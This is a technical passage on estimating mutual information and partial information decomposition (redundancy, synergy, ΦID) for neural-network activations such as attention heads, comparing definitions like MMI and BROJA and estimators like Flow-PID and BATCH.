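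The main simulation started with 10 pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers with a total MI of 4 bits. A separate random network expanded each side to 500 dimensions. The protocol gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits with 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 bits with 16,384 samples, and the second estimate is about three error bars below the true value. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits on the same kind of data.

In the noisy MNIST test, each pair consisted of a rotated and rescaled image of a digit and a different, noisy image of the same digit. The 784-pixel images shared only the digit's identity, so the true MI was about 3.3 bits. The protocol estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, but a kink in the curve suggested that it would underestimate MI with fewer than about 4,000 pairs.

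The true MI was unknown for noisy CIFAR images, which have 3,072 values each, because some classes look alike. With a pretrained image network in front of the critic, estimates settled at about 3 bits for 10 classes (maximum 3.3) and 4 bits for 100 classes (maximum 6.6). Without pretraining, the estimates were still rising at the largest sample sizes. The estimate can therefore be stable, but its accuracy can't be checked here without knowing the true MI.

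The protocol also did well on most of the 40 benchmark datasets of Czyż and colleagues, but its rejection rule did not identify the bad estimates. Six datasets had δ above 0.1 and a range cut to γ ≤ 5, yet all six estimates were within 0.04 nats of the truth. This is probably because a₁ is close to zero when the curve is nearly flat, so a harmless bend can make δ large.

Two datasets with spiral-shaped dependence had the opposite problem. Each had a true MI of 1.02 nats, but the protocol gave 0.69 ± 0.04 and 0.64 ± 0.04, with δ below 0.1. Widening the critic's hidden layers from 16 to 256 units raised the estimates to 0.99 and 1.04. Abdelaleem and colleagues say that δ identified the smaller critic as inadequate, but their results table does not support this for these two datasets. The error bar measures how well a line fits the estimates, and a line can fit very well even when the critic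 is too simple. Anyone using the protocol should therefore also try a larger critic.

### Do activations have the structure the protocol needs?

The protocol works only if the dependence between the two vectors lies in a few dimensions, however long the vectors are. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this by spreading the same 4 bits over more shared dimensions. They recovered the full amount with 10 dimensions but only part of it with 100, even from about 100,000 samples, and the estimates stayed far too low with 500. For Gaussian data, the number of samples needed to detect any MI grows roughly with the square of the number of shared dimensions.

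None of these tests used language-model activations. For exact MI, the condition probably fails on varied text, because two full activation vectors can each identify the entire prompt, and a prompt has far more than a few independent features. *Priors in Time* (2025) also found that the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary locally, rises steadily with position in the text. But that result describes each activation vector separately, and two heads might have only a small part of their information in common.

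The condition is more plausible for prompts built from a template, where only the subject, the verb and the tense change. The plateau test in step 4 gives some evidence about whether it holds. If the estimate keeps rising with k, the shared structure has more dimensions than the critic can yet capture. A plateau at small k is less conclusive, because with too few samples the critic may find only the strong shared dimensions and miss many weak ones.

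### Tokens from one text are not independent

A researcher with 100 texts of 1,000 tokens has 100,000 pairs of activations, but far fewer independent ones, because activations within a text are correlated. In the two language models that *Priors in Time* examined, the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in an activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tracked features, which are directions in activation space learned by a separate network. After a feature became active, the signal along its direction faded more slowly across tokens in natural documents than in a shuffled control.

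The effective sample size is the number of independent pairs that would estimate a correlation as precisely as the dependent pairs do. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, use a formula that is approximately

N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − u/N) rₓ(u) r_y(u)), summed over lags u from 1 to N − 1.

Here rₓ(u) is the autocorrelation of X at lag u, meaning the correlation between X's value at one token and X's value u tokens later, and r_y(u) is the same for Y. N_eff depends on the autocorrelations only through their product, so it equals N if either series has no autocorrelation.

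Suppose both autocorrelations are 0.9 at lag 1, 0.81 at lag 2, and so on. Then 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,050 independent samples, or about 100 if the lag-1 value is 0.99. The smaller effective sample increases the bias of the Gaussian formula. For two independent 8-dimensional summaries, the bias is 0.003 nats if the tokens are independent and 0.03 nats if every coordinate has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9 that decays as above.

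Significance tests are affected more. For two independent Gaussian series, a test meant to give 5% false positives would give about 53% in the first case and 84% in the second. Collecting more tokens doesn't help, because N_eff stays the same fraction of N. On brain-imaging data, Cliff and colleagues found false-positive rates above 80% for a standard MI test set at 5%. Filtering out the autocorrelation first failed to control the rate in almost all their cases.

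The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that a series behaves the same way throughout, and *Priors in Time* found that activations do not. The simplest solution is to use more prompts and take one token from each, which is easy when the researcher can run the model at will.

If that isn't possible, the prompt should be the unit of resampling. All tokens from a prompt go into the same subset when checking for drift, and on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. Otherwise a critic can learn to recognise individual texts, and the held-out estimate may keep rising even as the critic overfits. The critic's shuffled pairs should also combine tokens from different prompts.

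Shuffling individual tokens destroys the autocorrelation as well as the dependence between X and Y, so the shuffled estimates come out too low and too similar to each other. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) warns that such permutation tests for MI produce false positives. A better shuffle pairs the whole X series from one prompt with the whole Y series from another, matching them by position. This keeps each series' autocorrelation and any MI that arises only because both units change with position.

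With a single long text, one can cut the X series into blocks and shuffle their order while leaving Y unchanged, as *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) does with blocks of 5 samples. Blocks of activations would have to be much longer, perhaps hundreds of tokens, to preserve most of the autocorrelation.

The two shuffles test different claims. Suppose two neurons are both on throughout French texts and off throughout English ones. Swapping series between prompts breaks this match, so the real MI is far above the shuffled values. Shuffling blocks within each text preserves the match, so the real and shuffled estimates are the same. The neurons share information about the language of the text, but their activity is not otherwise linked from token to token.

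## Choosing a definition of redundancy and synergy

Mutual information has a single value for any given probability distribution, though that value can be hard to estimate, whereas the amounts of redundancy and synergy also depend on which definition is used. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 definitions and report no consensus on which is best.

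### Three equations for four atoms

For sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, write R for redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for the unique information of each source, and S for synergy. Each source's MI with the target is the part it shares plus the part only it has, and the pair's MI is the sum of all four atoms:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

PID has three equations and four unknowns, so it needs one more definition. Defining the redundancy R is enough, because subtraction then gives the unique terms U₁ and U₂, and the synergy is S = R − C, where C is the co-information. For the same data, a definition that gives 0.1 bits more redundancy therefore also gives 0.1 bits more synergy.

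*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) shows that if no atom may be negative, the redundancy R must be at least C, at least zero, and at most the smaller of the two sources' MIs. For the AND gate, each input gives 0.311 bits and the pair gives 0.811, so the redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits and the synergy anything from 0.189 to 0.5 bits.

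### I_min and MMI

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced PID together with a redundancy measure called I_min. It starts from the information that a source provides about one particular value y of the target:

I(Xᵢ;y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)], summed over the values x of Xᵢ.

For each outcome y, I_min takes the information each of the two sources gives about y, keeps the smaller value, and then averages over y. It measures how much information about each outcome one can count on getting from either source. Its main advantages are that it works for any number of sources and never gives a negative atom.

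In the AND gate, each input gives 0.082 bits about an output of 0 and 1 bit about an output of 1. The output is 0 three-quarters of the time, so the average, which is the redundancy, is 0.75 × 0.082 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.311 bits. This is all the information either input has about the output, so there is no unique information and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

MMI redundancy compares the sources after averaging:

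R = min[I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)].

Minimum mutual information (MMI) redundancy is the amount of information the less informative source provides about the target. Barrett proposed it for Gaussian variables. According to Liardi and colleagues, it gives the same decomposition of Gaussian variables as I_min and BROJA if there are two sources and the target is a single number. It needs only three MI values, which makes it convenient for continuous activations. Riedl and Rosas use it but warn that it may not suit non-Gaussian variables.

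Putting MMI into the three equations gives

S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max[I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)],

so everything the pair provides beyond the better source counts as synergy. The weaker source never has any unique information. The two inputs of an AND gate are equally informative, so MMI gives the same 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy as I_min.

Both measures give a stranger result for the two-bit copy, in which X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and the target is the pair, Y = (X₁,X₂). Each value of Y has probability 1/4, and seeing either source raises the probability of the true value to 1/2, so each source provides 1 bit of information about Y. I_min and MMI therefore both give 1 bit of redundancy. The pair provides 2 bits, so the equations leave no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

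But the sources are two unrelated coin flips, and one reveals only the first half of the target and the other only the second. In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) argued that I_min does not fully capture redundancy, and proposed an alternative for two sources. As Matthias and colleagues summarise the objection, I_min does not distinguish between providing the same amount of information and providing the same information.

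### BROJA

BROJA, named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, is justified by decision theory. Suppose someone must make a choice whose reward depends on Y and can look at only one source, X₁ or X₂. If X₂ allows at least as high an expected reward as X₁ in every such problem, then X₁ has no unique information about Y.

The expected reward from looking at one source depends only on how that source relates to Y. The unique information should therefore depend only on the two tables of probabilities p(x₁,y) and p(x₂,y), and not on how the sources relate to each other. BROJA considers every joint distribution Q that has the same two tables as the real one, and takes the lowest conditional MI among them:

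U₁ = min over Q of I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂).

*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) states two assumptions that single out BROJA among non-negative decompositions. The first is that unique information depends only on the two tables. The second is that the tables alone are never enough to establish that synergy exists, so some Q with the same tables has no synergy.

For the AND gate, one Q with the right tables makes the two inputs always equal. Half the time both are 0 and the output is 0. The other half, both are 1 and the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under this Q, X₁ adds no information about the output once X₂ is known, so U₁ is zero. By symmetry U₂ is also zero, and the atoms match those of I_min and MMI.

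For the two-bit copy, the real distribution is the only Q that matches the tables, because Y determines X₁ and X₂. If Y is (0,1), for example, X₁ must be 0 and X₂ must be 1. U₁ is then I(X₁;Y|X₂) = 1 bit, and U₂ is also 1 bit. Redundancy and synergy are both zero.

Liardi and colleagues report the objection that BROJA overestimates redundancy by inflating the correlation between sources. In the AND calculation, for example, the minimisation replaced two independent inputs with two identical ones. BROJA is also defined only for two sources.

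Adding detail to the target can also remove synergy under BROJA. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the target is the exclusive-or of two independent bits, and the synergy is 1 bit. If the target also includes the two bits, it is equivalent to the pair, and the synergy is zero. Two heads could therefore have synergy about one logit difference but none about a larger set of logits that includes it.

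### Negative atoms

Pointwise measures assign a redundancy to each individual outcome and then average. Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral proposed one in 2021, based on shared exclusions. It measures what someone would learn from a hint that X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂ (or both), without being told which:

r = log₂ [p(y | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / p(y)].

In the two-bit copy, suppose both bits are 0. The hint that at least one of them is 0 rules out (1,1) and leaves three equally likely possibilities. The probability of the true value rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, cited by Liardi and colleagues, argues for calling this redundancy because independent sources can happen to rule out the same possibilities. Here each bit on its own rules out (1,1).

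The hint can also make the true value of Y less likely. Suppose Y is the exclusive-or of two bits and both are 0, so Y is 0. The hint leaves (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) as possible inputs, and Y is 1 in two of these three cases. The probability of the true value falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The same happens for the other three inputs, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3) ≈ −0.585 bits. Supporters of pointwise measures interpret negative values as misinformation.

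A negative redundancy also changes the other atoms. Each input of the exclusive-or has zero MI with Y, so each must have +0.585 bits of unique information to cancel the negative redundancy, and the synergy is 0.415 bits instead of 1. It is hard to tell from these numbers what either unit carries, although the hint gives the redundancy itself a clear meaning.

| Atoms in bits | AND: redundancy | AND: unique to each | AND: synergy | Two-bit copy: redundancy | Two-bit copy: unique to each | Two-bit copy: synergy |
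|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

### Two heads with separate facts

The two-bit copy could plausibly describe two attention heads. Suppose a sentence needs one of the verbs "was", "were", "is" and "are", all equally likely. One head carries only the tense, and another carries whether the subject is singular or plural. The right verb is equivalent to the pair of bits.

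BROJA gives each head 1 bit of unique information, whereas MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Without the tense head, the remaining head does not distinguish "was" from "is", so MMI's redundancy value wrongly suggests that one head could replace the other. Its synergy value is also misleading, because each head's bit is useful without the other.

A short calculation shows how far the two definitions can differ. If R, U₁ and U₂ are the BROJA values, then MMI redundancy is

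min(R + U₁, R + U₂) = R + min(U₁,U₂),

and MMI synergy is higher than BROJA synergy by the same min(U₁,U₂). MMI therefore turns unique information into equal amounts of redundancy and synergy whenever both sources have some. The two definitions agree if either source has no unique information, as in the AND gate and the exclusive-or, so testing software on those two gates cannot reveal the difference.

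We would expect two heads that specialise in different things to each have unique information, so a map of MMI synergy between heads could partly reflect their specialisation.

### Properties that cannot all hold

Researchers have tried to choose a definition by listing properties that any good measure should have. Williams and Beer started with three axioms: the order of the sources doesn't matter, the redundancy of a single source is its MI with the target, and adding a source never increases redundancy. The main impossibility results involve four other properties.

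- **Non-negativity:** no atom is below zero.
- **Relabelling invariance:** renaming a variable's values changes nothing.
- **Identity:** if the target is the pair (X₁,X₂), their redundancy is I(X₁;X₂). A weaker version requires only that independent sources have zero redundancy about their own pair.
- **Target chain rule:** redundancy about (Y₁,Y₂) equals redundancy about Y₁ plus redundancy about Y₂ given Y₁.

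All four measures satisfy relabelling invariance. They differ on the rest.

| Measure | Non-negative | Identity | Target chain rule | More than two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MMI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BROJA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shared exclusions | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Rauh and colleagues proved that, with three sources, no measure can satisfy non-negativity, identity and the Williams–Beer axioms together. Matthias and colleagues give a version of this result with weaker assumptions. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let X₃ be their exclusive-or, and let the target be all three.

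1. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, but all three together provide only 2 bits. If no atom is negative, three separate bits cannot fit into 2, so at least one pair of sources must have positive redundancy.
2. Any two of the sources determine the third, so the target is a relabelling of any pair. The sources in each pair are independent, so the weak identity property requires every pair to have zero redundancy.

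These conclusions contradict each other, so no PID for three or more sources can combine non-negativity, relabelling invariance and the weak identity property. Rauh and colleagues had used relabelling invariance without stating it, and the proof does not need the third Williams–Beer axiom. The three properties are compatible for two sources, where BROJA has them all, but no extension of BROJA to three sources can keep all three.

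Matthias and colleagues also proved that non-negativity, relabelling invariance and the target chain rule are incompatible, even with two sources. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, Z their exclusive-or, and the pair (X₁,Z) the target. The chain rule then gives two ways to add up the redundancy.

1. Start with X₁. Source X₂ knows nothing about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once X₁ is given, source X₁ is a constant and can say nothing about Z, so the redundancy is again zero. The total is 0 bits.
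2. Start with Z. Neither source alone knows anything about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once Z is given, each source determines the other, so both know X₁ completely and share 1 bit about it. The total is 1 bit.

Only the order of the target's two parts changed, and under relabelling invariance that order cannot matter. The contradiction follows even without full non-negativity, as long as a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it.

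Liardi and colleagues independently proved the related result that no measure can satisfy both the Williams–Beer axioms and the target chain rule. They also encoded the known theorems in an automatic theorem prover, which showed that, for two sources, keeping the Williams–Beer axioms requires giving up only one of 20 properties, the chain rule. BROJA satisfies 16 of the properties, more than any other measure they checked.

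Without the chain rule, the redundancy between heads about tense plus their redundancy about number given tense may not equal their redundancy about the verb. A researcher who wants the atoms for the verb must therefore decompose the information about the verb directly.

The theorems do not rule out a measure that has all the desired properties on some restricted class of distributions. The counterexamples also use discrete variables, so Matthias and colleagues leave open whether a measure defined only for continuous variables could have all of them.

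### Does the problem settle the choice?

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge these conflicts and conclude that no definition is best for every purpose. They advise researchers to choose one based on domain knowledge and the properties of the data and the problem, and note that many definitions agree in practice.

The advice works if the question already implies what should count as redundancy. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, look for repetitive steps in the reasoning that language models write before answering. Their sources are the current step and all earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. A step that adds a new fact is not repetitive, even if it is exactly as informative as the earlier steps, so BROJA fits better than MMI.

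Halder and colleagues use BROJA. Their score compares redundancy with the unique information of the current step and with synergy. It identified redundant steps with an accuracy over 10 points higher than baselines that used text similarity or information gain. Neither baseline uses PID, so the result doesn't show that BROJA works better here than another definition would.

The choice of definition also matters little if one source has almost no MI with the target. Redundancy is at most that MI under any non-negative definition, so all such definitions give nearly the same synergy. Riedl and Rosas rely on this when they argue that people and AI systems have synergy on questions that are hard for the person and that the AI system cannot answer alone.

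Their own test for emergence is a harder case. It takes the states of two parts as the sources and their joint state at a later time as the target. Positive synergy indicates a capacity for emergence. Suppose one head's activity shows whether a text is in French or English, another head's activity shows whether it is formal or informal, and the two features are independent and stay the same throughout each text. The later joint state is then a copy of the two earlier bits. MMI gives 1 bit of synergy, so the pair passes the test, while BROJA gives zero, so the pair fails.

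The agreement between definitions for Gaussian variables doesn't apply here, because it requires the target to be a single number, and the target, the joint later state, is two numbers.

There is a reasonable argument for assigning 1 bit of synergy to the two-bit copy, but that bit is no evidence that two heads interact, because copying any two independent fair bits gives the same result. The argument uses another measure, which Riedl and Rosas describe in their appendix. It defines synergy as the most information a signal can carry about the target while carrying none about either source alone. For the AND gate, the best signal is whether the two inputs differ, which gives 0.311 bits. For the two-bit copy, the same signal gives 1 bit, because neither bit alone reveals whether the two match.

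Researchers can therefore use the problem to choose a definition, but only if they first state what the synergy is supposed to show. Classifying a system as emergent whenever its synergy is above zero leaves this unspecified, and the same system can count as emergent under one definition but not another.

Following Riedl and Rosas's reporting guidelines would reveal the problem. They recommend adding a second measure from a different family, which could give a different result, and testing on an example where MMI and BROJA differ. But the study they present as an application, on groups of language-model agents, compared MMI with I_min, and those two measures give the same result on the two-bit copy. Comparing the result with shuffled data would also help. Pairing one head's series with the other head's series from a different text leaves the 1 bit of MMI synergy unchanged, so it does not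 depend on any link between the heads.

### More than two sources

With three sources, some information may be available from X₁ and also from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from X₂ or X₃ alone. This information is redundant between X₁ and the pair but synergistic within the pair, so it needs its own atom.

In general, each atom corresponds to one possible collection of source groups that can provide a piece of information. If a group can provide it, so can every larger group that contains it. The collection always includes the full set of sources and never includes the empty set. Matthias and colleagues give the number of possible collections as a Dedekind number minus two, which grows extremely fast with the number of sources.

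| Sources | Atoms | Equations from MI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

Williams and Beer solved this by arranging the atoms in a redundancy lattice, which orders them by how widely the information is available. Information available from every source on its own is at the bottom, and information available only from all the sources together is at the top. Given a redundancy measure for every collection of groups of sources, each atom is the redundancy at its place in the lattice minus the sum of all the atoms below it.

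A full decomposition is impractical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. Riedl and Rosas list several alternatives, such as computing only selected atoms, using a coarser decomposition, or decomposing small subsets and combining the results. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triplets. Decomposing a pair takes little computation, but pairs can miss synergy among larger groups. For example, if Y is 1 when an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, each pair of bits has zero MI with Y, while all three together have 1 bit.

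A less demanding option is to skip estimating separate atoms. The redundancy–synergy index is the sum of each source's MI with the target, minus the MI between all the sources together and the target. For two sources, this is the co-information. The index counts shared information repeatedly, so if ten sources are all copies of a target that is a fair bit, it equals 9 bits even though the target has only 1 bit of entropy.

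O-information has no target and measures how n units depend on one another:

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all units except Xᵢ)], summed over the n units.

A positive O-information means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. For three units, O-information equals the co-information. Redundancy and synergy can still cancel with any number of units, and less redundancy lowers O-information just as more synergy does. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend also reporting a measure of total dependence.

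### ΦID: two parts at two times

PID has several sources but treats the target as a single variable. Mediano and colleagues developed integrated information decomposition (ΦID) for two parts of a system observed at two successive times. For heads, the times can be successive tokens. If X₁ and X₂ are the earlier states and X₁′ and X₂′ the later ones, ΦID decomposes

I(X₁,X₂; X₁′,X₂′).

At both the earlier and the later time, information can be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second part, or synergistic. Pairing each option at the earlier time with each option at the later time gives 16 atoms. The atom U₁→U₁ is information that stays in the first part, U₁→U₂ is information that moves from the first part to the second, and S→S is information that only the two parts together carry at both times.

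Solving for the 16 atoms requires 16 equations. Nine come from the mutual informations between one or both parts at the earlier time and one or both parts at the later time. Six more come from a PID redundancy measure, which gives the redundancy of the two earlier states about each choice of later states, and of the two later states about each choice of earlier states. The last equation needs a new definition, double redundancy, which is the information that both parts have at the earlier time and both still have at the later time. The usual extension of MMI defines it as the smallest of the four mutual informations between one part's earlier state and one part's later state.

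Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues apply ΦID with MMI to attention heads, so it is worth computing what this combination gives for two units that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose each unit has its own independent fair bit and keeps it, so that X₁′ = X₁ and X₂′ = X₂. The double redundancy is zero, because X₁ has no MI with X₂′. But each unit has 1 bit of MI with the joint state at the other time, so MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy in each direction. Solving the equations gives these atoms, in bits:

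| Earlier form | Later: redundant | Later: unique to 1 | Later: unique to 2 | Later: synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unique to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The atoms sum to the correct total of 2 bits, but S→S alone is 2 bits, and four atoms are negative even though MMI never gives negative atoms in an ordinary PID. If we calculate the 6 redundancies with BROJA instead and the double redundancy is still zero, the only non-zero atoms are U₁→U₁ and U₂→U₂, with 1 bit each.

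The result for MMI holds for any two independent units, not only for bits. S→S is twice the smaller of the two units' MIs with their own next states, and R→R is zero. Two heads that each follow a slowly changing feature of the text can therefore have high ΦID synergy even if they are not connected.

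## Estimating the decomposition from data

Every definition in the previous section requires the exact joint distribution of the sources and the target. A researcher who has only samples must estimate the three mutual informations in the PID equations and, for most definitions, a fourth quantity that determines the redundancy. Values below are in nats unless stated otherwise.

MMI needs no fourth quantity, so it works with any MI estimator. But MMI synergy is the pair's MI minus the better source's MI, and the errors in those two estimates may not cancel. Suppose the true MI is 4 nats for the better source and 6 nats for the pair, so the synergy is 2 nats. InfoNCE with a batch of 128 cannot return more than 4.85 nats for the pair, so if the single-source estimate is correct, the estimated synergy is at most 0.85 nats.

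### Binning followed by optimisation

BROJA requires a search over distributions. With binned data, the calculation has four steps.

1. Bin both sources and the target, and count samples to get the frequencies p̂(x₁,x₂,y).
2. From these, compute the two source-target tables, p̂(x₁,y) and p̂(x₂,y).
3. Among all distributions Q with the same two tables, find the one with the lowest I_Q(X₁,X₂;Y). This minimum is the union information, which equals R + U₁ + U₂.
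4. Subtract to get the atoms: S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − union, U₁ = union − I(X₂;Y), U₂ = union − I(X₁;Y), and R = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − union.

The problem is convex, so any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum. If the search stops before reaching it, the estimate of union information is too high. This makes both unique terms too high and redundancy and synergy too low, all by the same amount.

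With 8 bins per variable, Q has only 512 entries. But two groups of ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible states each, so Q has over a million entries for each value of the target. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) note in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* that the number of variables to optimise can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. High-dimensional sources therefore need a coarse summary first. Halder and colleagues, for example, discretise embeddings of the reasoning steps and the answer before estimating the atoms.

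*Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021) extends BROJA's unique information to continuous variables without binning. It uses copulas, which describe the dependence between variables separately from their individual distributions. Venkatesh and colleagues expect this method to require too much computation in high dimensions.

### Gaussian data

If the sources and target are jointly Gaussian, their covariance matrix determines all four atoms. When the target is a single number, MMI and BROJA agree, so the Gaussian MI formula is enough to compute the atoms.

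Suppose the target Y has variance 1, and two neurons each equal Y plus independent noise of variance 1. Each neuron has ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats of MI with Y, and the pair has ½ ln 3 = 0.55 nats. The redundancy is 0.35 nats and the synergy is 0.20 nats. Venkatesh and colleagues explain that this synergy comes from averaging, since the mean of two noisy readings is more accurate than either one. Two heads with noisy copies of the same signal would also have synergy.

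With a vector as the target, MMI again counts unique information as redundancy and synergy. In another example from Venkatesh and colleagues, the target is a pair of independent numbers, and each source contains both numbers with noise. Suppose the first source amplifies the first number threefold and the second source does the same to the second number. BROJA adds up the atoms of the two independent parts, giving 0.80 nats of unique information for each source and 0.10 nats of synergy. MMI gives no unique information and 0.90 nats of synergy.

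For vector targets, Venkatesh and colleagues search only over Gaussian distributions Q. The source-target covariances are fixed, so the only free quantity is the covariance between the two sources, which has 4,096 entries for two 64-dimensional heads. The algorithm repeatedly takes a descent step and then adjusts the result so that it is a valid covariance matrix.

Searching only over Gaussians does not miss a lower minimum. Venkatesh and colleagues conjectured this, and Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*. Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian leaves the most uncertainty about the target once the sources are known, so replacing any candidate Q with the Gaussian of the same covariance cannot raise the MI. The replacement also preserves the two source-target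 distributions, because they were already Gaussian.

The calculation itself is accurate. Venkatesh and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a known system until each variable had 128 dimensions, and the relative error stayed below one millionth. Thin-PID, an algorithm from Zhao and colleagues, was over ten times as fast when both sources had more than 100 dimensions. These tests started from exact covariance matrices, so they don't measure errors from small samples.

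They also assume Gaussian data. Venkatesh and colleagues found that the method came close to the true BROJA values for simulated Poisson spike counts. But it fails on an exclusive-or, where every pair of variables is uncorrelated, so the fitted Gaussian has no dependence and every atom is zero.

### Trained estimators for long vectors

Flow-PID, also from Zhao and colleagues, trains three normalizing flows, one for each source and one for the target. The training makes each source-target pair as close to Gaussian as possible, and Thin-PID then decomposes the transformed data. The flows are invertible, so they leave the true atoms unchanged.

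Zhao and colleagues tested this method on Gaussian data distorted with invertible nonlinear functions. They compared it with Venkatesh and colleagues' method, applied to the covariance of a million distorted samples.

| Dimensions of X₁, X₂ and Y | Method | Redundancy | Unique to X₁ | Unique to X₂ | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | Truth | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| | Covariance only | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
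| | Flow-PID | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 100, 60, 2 | Truth | 5.71 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.57 |
| | Covariance only | 1.48 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.13 |
| | Flow-PID | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |

The covariance method assigns the larger unique term to the wrong source in both cases. Flow-PID ranks the four atoms correctly in these cases and at two intermediate sizes, but it estimates synergy at only 44% to 78% of the true value.

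Making the source-target pairs Gaussian is not enough to recover synergy. Let X₁, X₂ and Z be independent zero-mean Gaussians, and let Y have the magnitude of Z and the sign of X₁X₂. Every pair among X₁, X₂ and Y is already Gaussian and independent, so the flows don't need to transform them. The two sources together determine the sign of Y, which is 1 bit of pure synergy, but the Gaussian formula gives zero.

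Liang and colleagues introduced a different estimator, BATCH, in 2023. It allows long continuous vectors as sources but requires a target with a few possible values. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, adapt it to models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The sources are the averaged image embeddings and the averaged text embeddings, and the target is the model's answer. BATCH does BROJA's search with neural networks:

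1. Take a batch of n samples. For each possible answer y, one network turns every image vector into a shorter vector, and another does the same for the text vectors.
2. For each y, compute the exponential of the dot product between every image vector and every text vector. The resulting n × n table is a first guess at Q(x₁,x₂,y).
3. Rescale the rows and columns in turn until their sums match the required source-target probabilities. This is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm.
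4. Compute I_Q(X₁,X₂;Y) and adjust the networks' weights to lower it.
5. After training, compute the union information on held-out samples and subtract as in the binned method.

(For redundancy, Xiu and colleagues print a formula that sets it equal to the union information. This conflicts with their own PID equations, because the union information also includes both unique terms.)

Xiu and colleagues used 1,500 to 3,246 samples to train the networks and 500 to 1,083 to compute the atoms. The networks had three layers and 32 hidden units and were trained for 8 epochs.

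The estimator also needs the probability of each answer given the image, the text or both. Xiu and colleagues get these from the model under study. To leave out one input, they replace its embeddings with random noise that has the same mean and spread. If the total score of the candidate answers is below a threshold, they replace the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution.

Replacing the image with noise is a convenient approximation, but the probability of an answer given the text should be an average over the images that go with that text. A model that receives noise may answer quite differently. The three sets of probabilities then may not fit any single joint distribution, although the PID equations assume one. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their atoms depend on how they remove an input.

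They also checked whether the results depended on how they summarised the embeddings. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the synergy on one dataset was 1.112 whether they used the average, the maximum or the last vector. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that the source vectors barely affect the estimate and the answer probabilities determine nearly all of it.

Zhao and colleagues compared BATCH with Flow-PID on artificial data in which only one atom was present.

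| Only atom present | Truth | BATCH | Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Unique to X₁ | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Synergy | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Both methods did worst on synergy, and both also found about 0.1 of redundancy in the synergy-only data.

BATCH and Flow-PID can disagree widely on real data. For UR-FUNNY, a dataset for detecting humour, the four atoms for audio and text add up to 0.17 with BATCH and 1.37 with Flow-PID. The Flow-PID total is impossible in either bits or nats, because UR-FUNNY has only two labels, humorous or not, and the total therefore cannot exceed 1 bit (0.69 nats). Zhao and colleagues nevertheless regard the higher totals as more plausible, given how accurately models predict the labels. Comparing the total with the entropy of the target is quick and should be routine.

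### Why small samples inflate synergy

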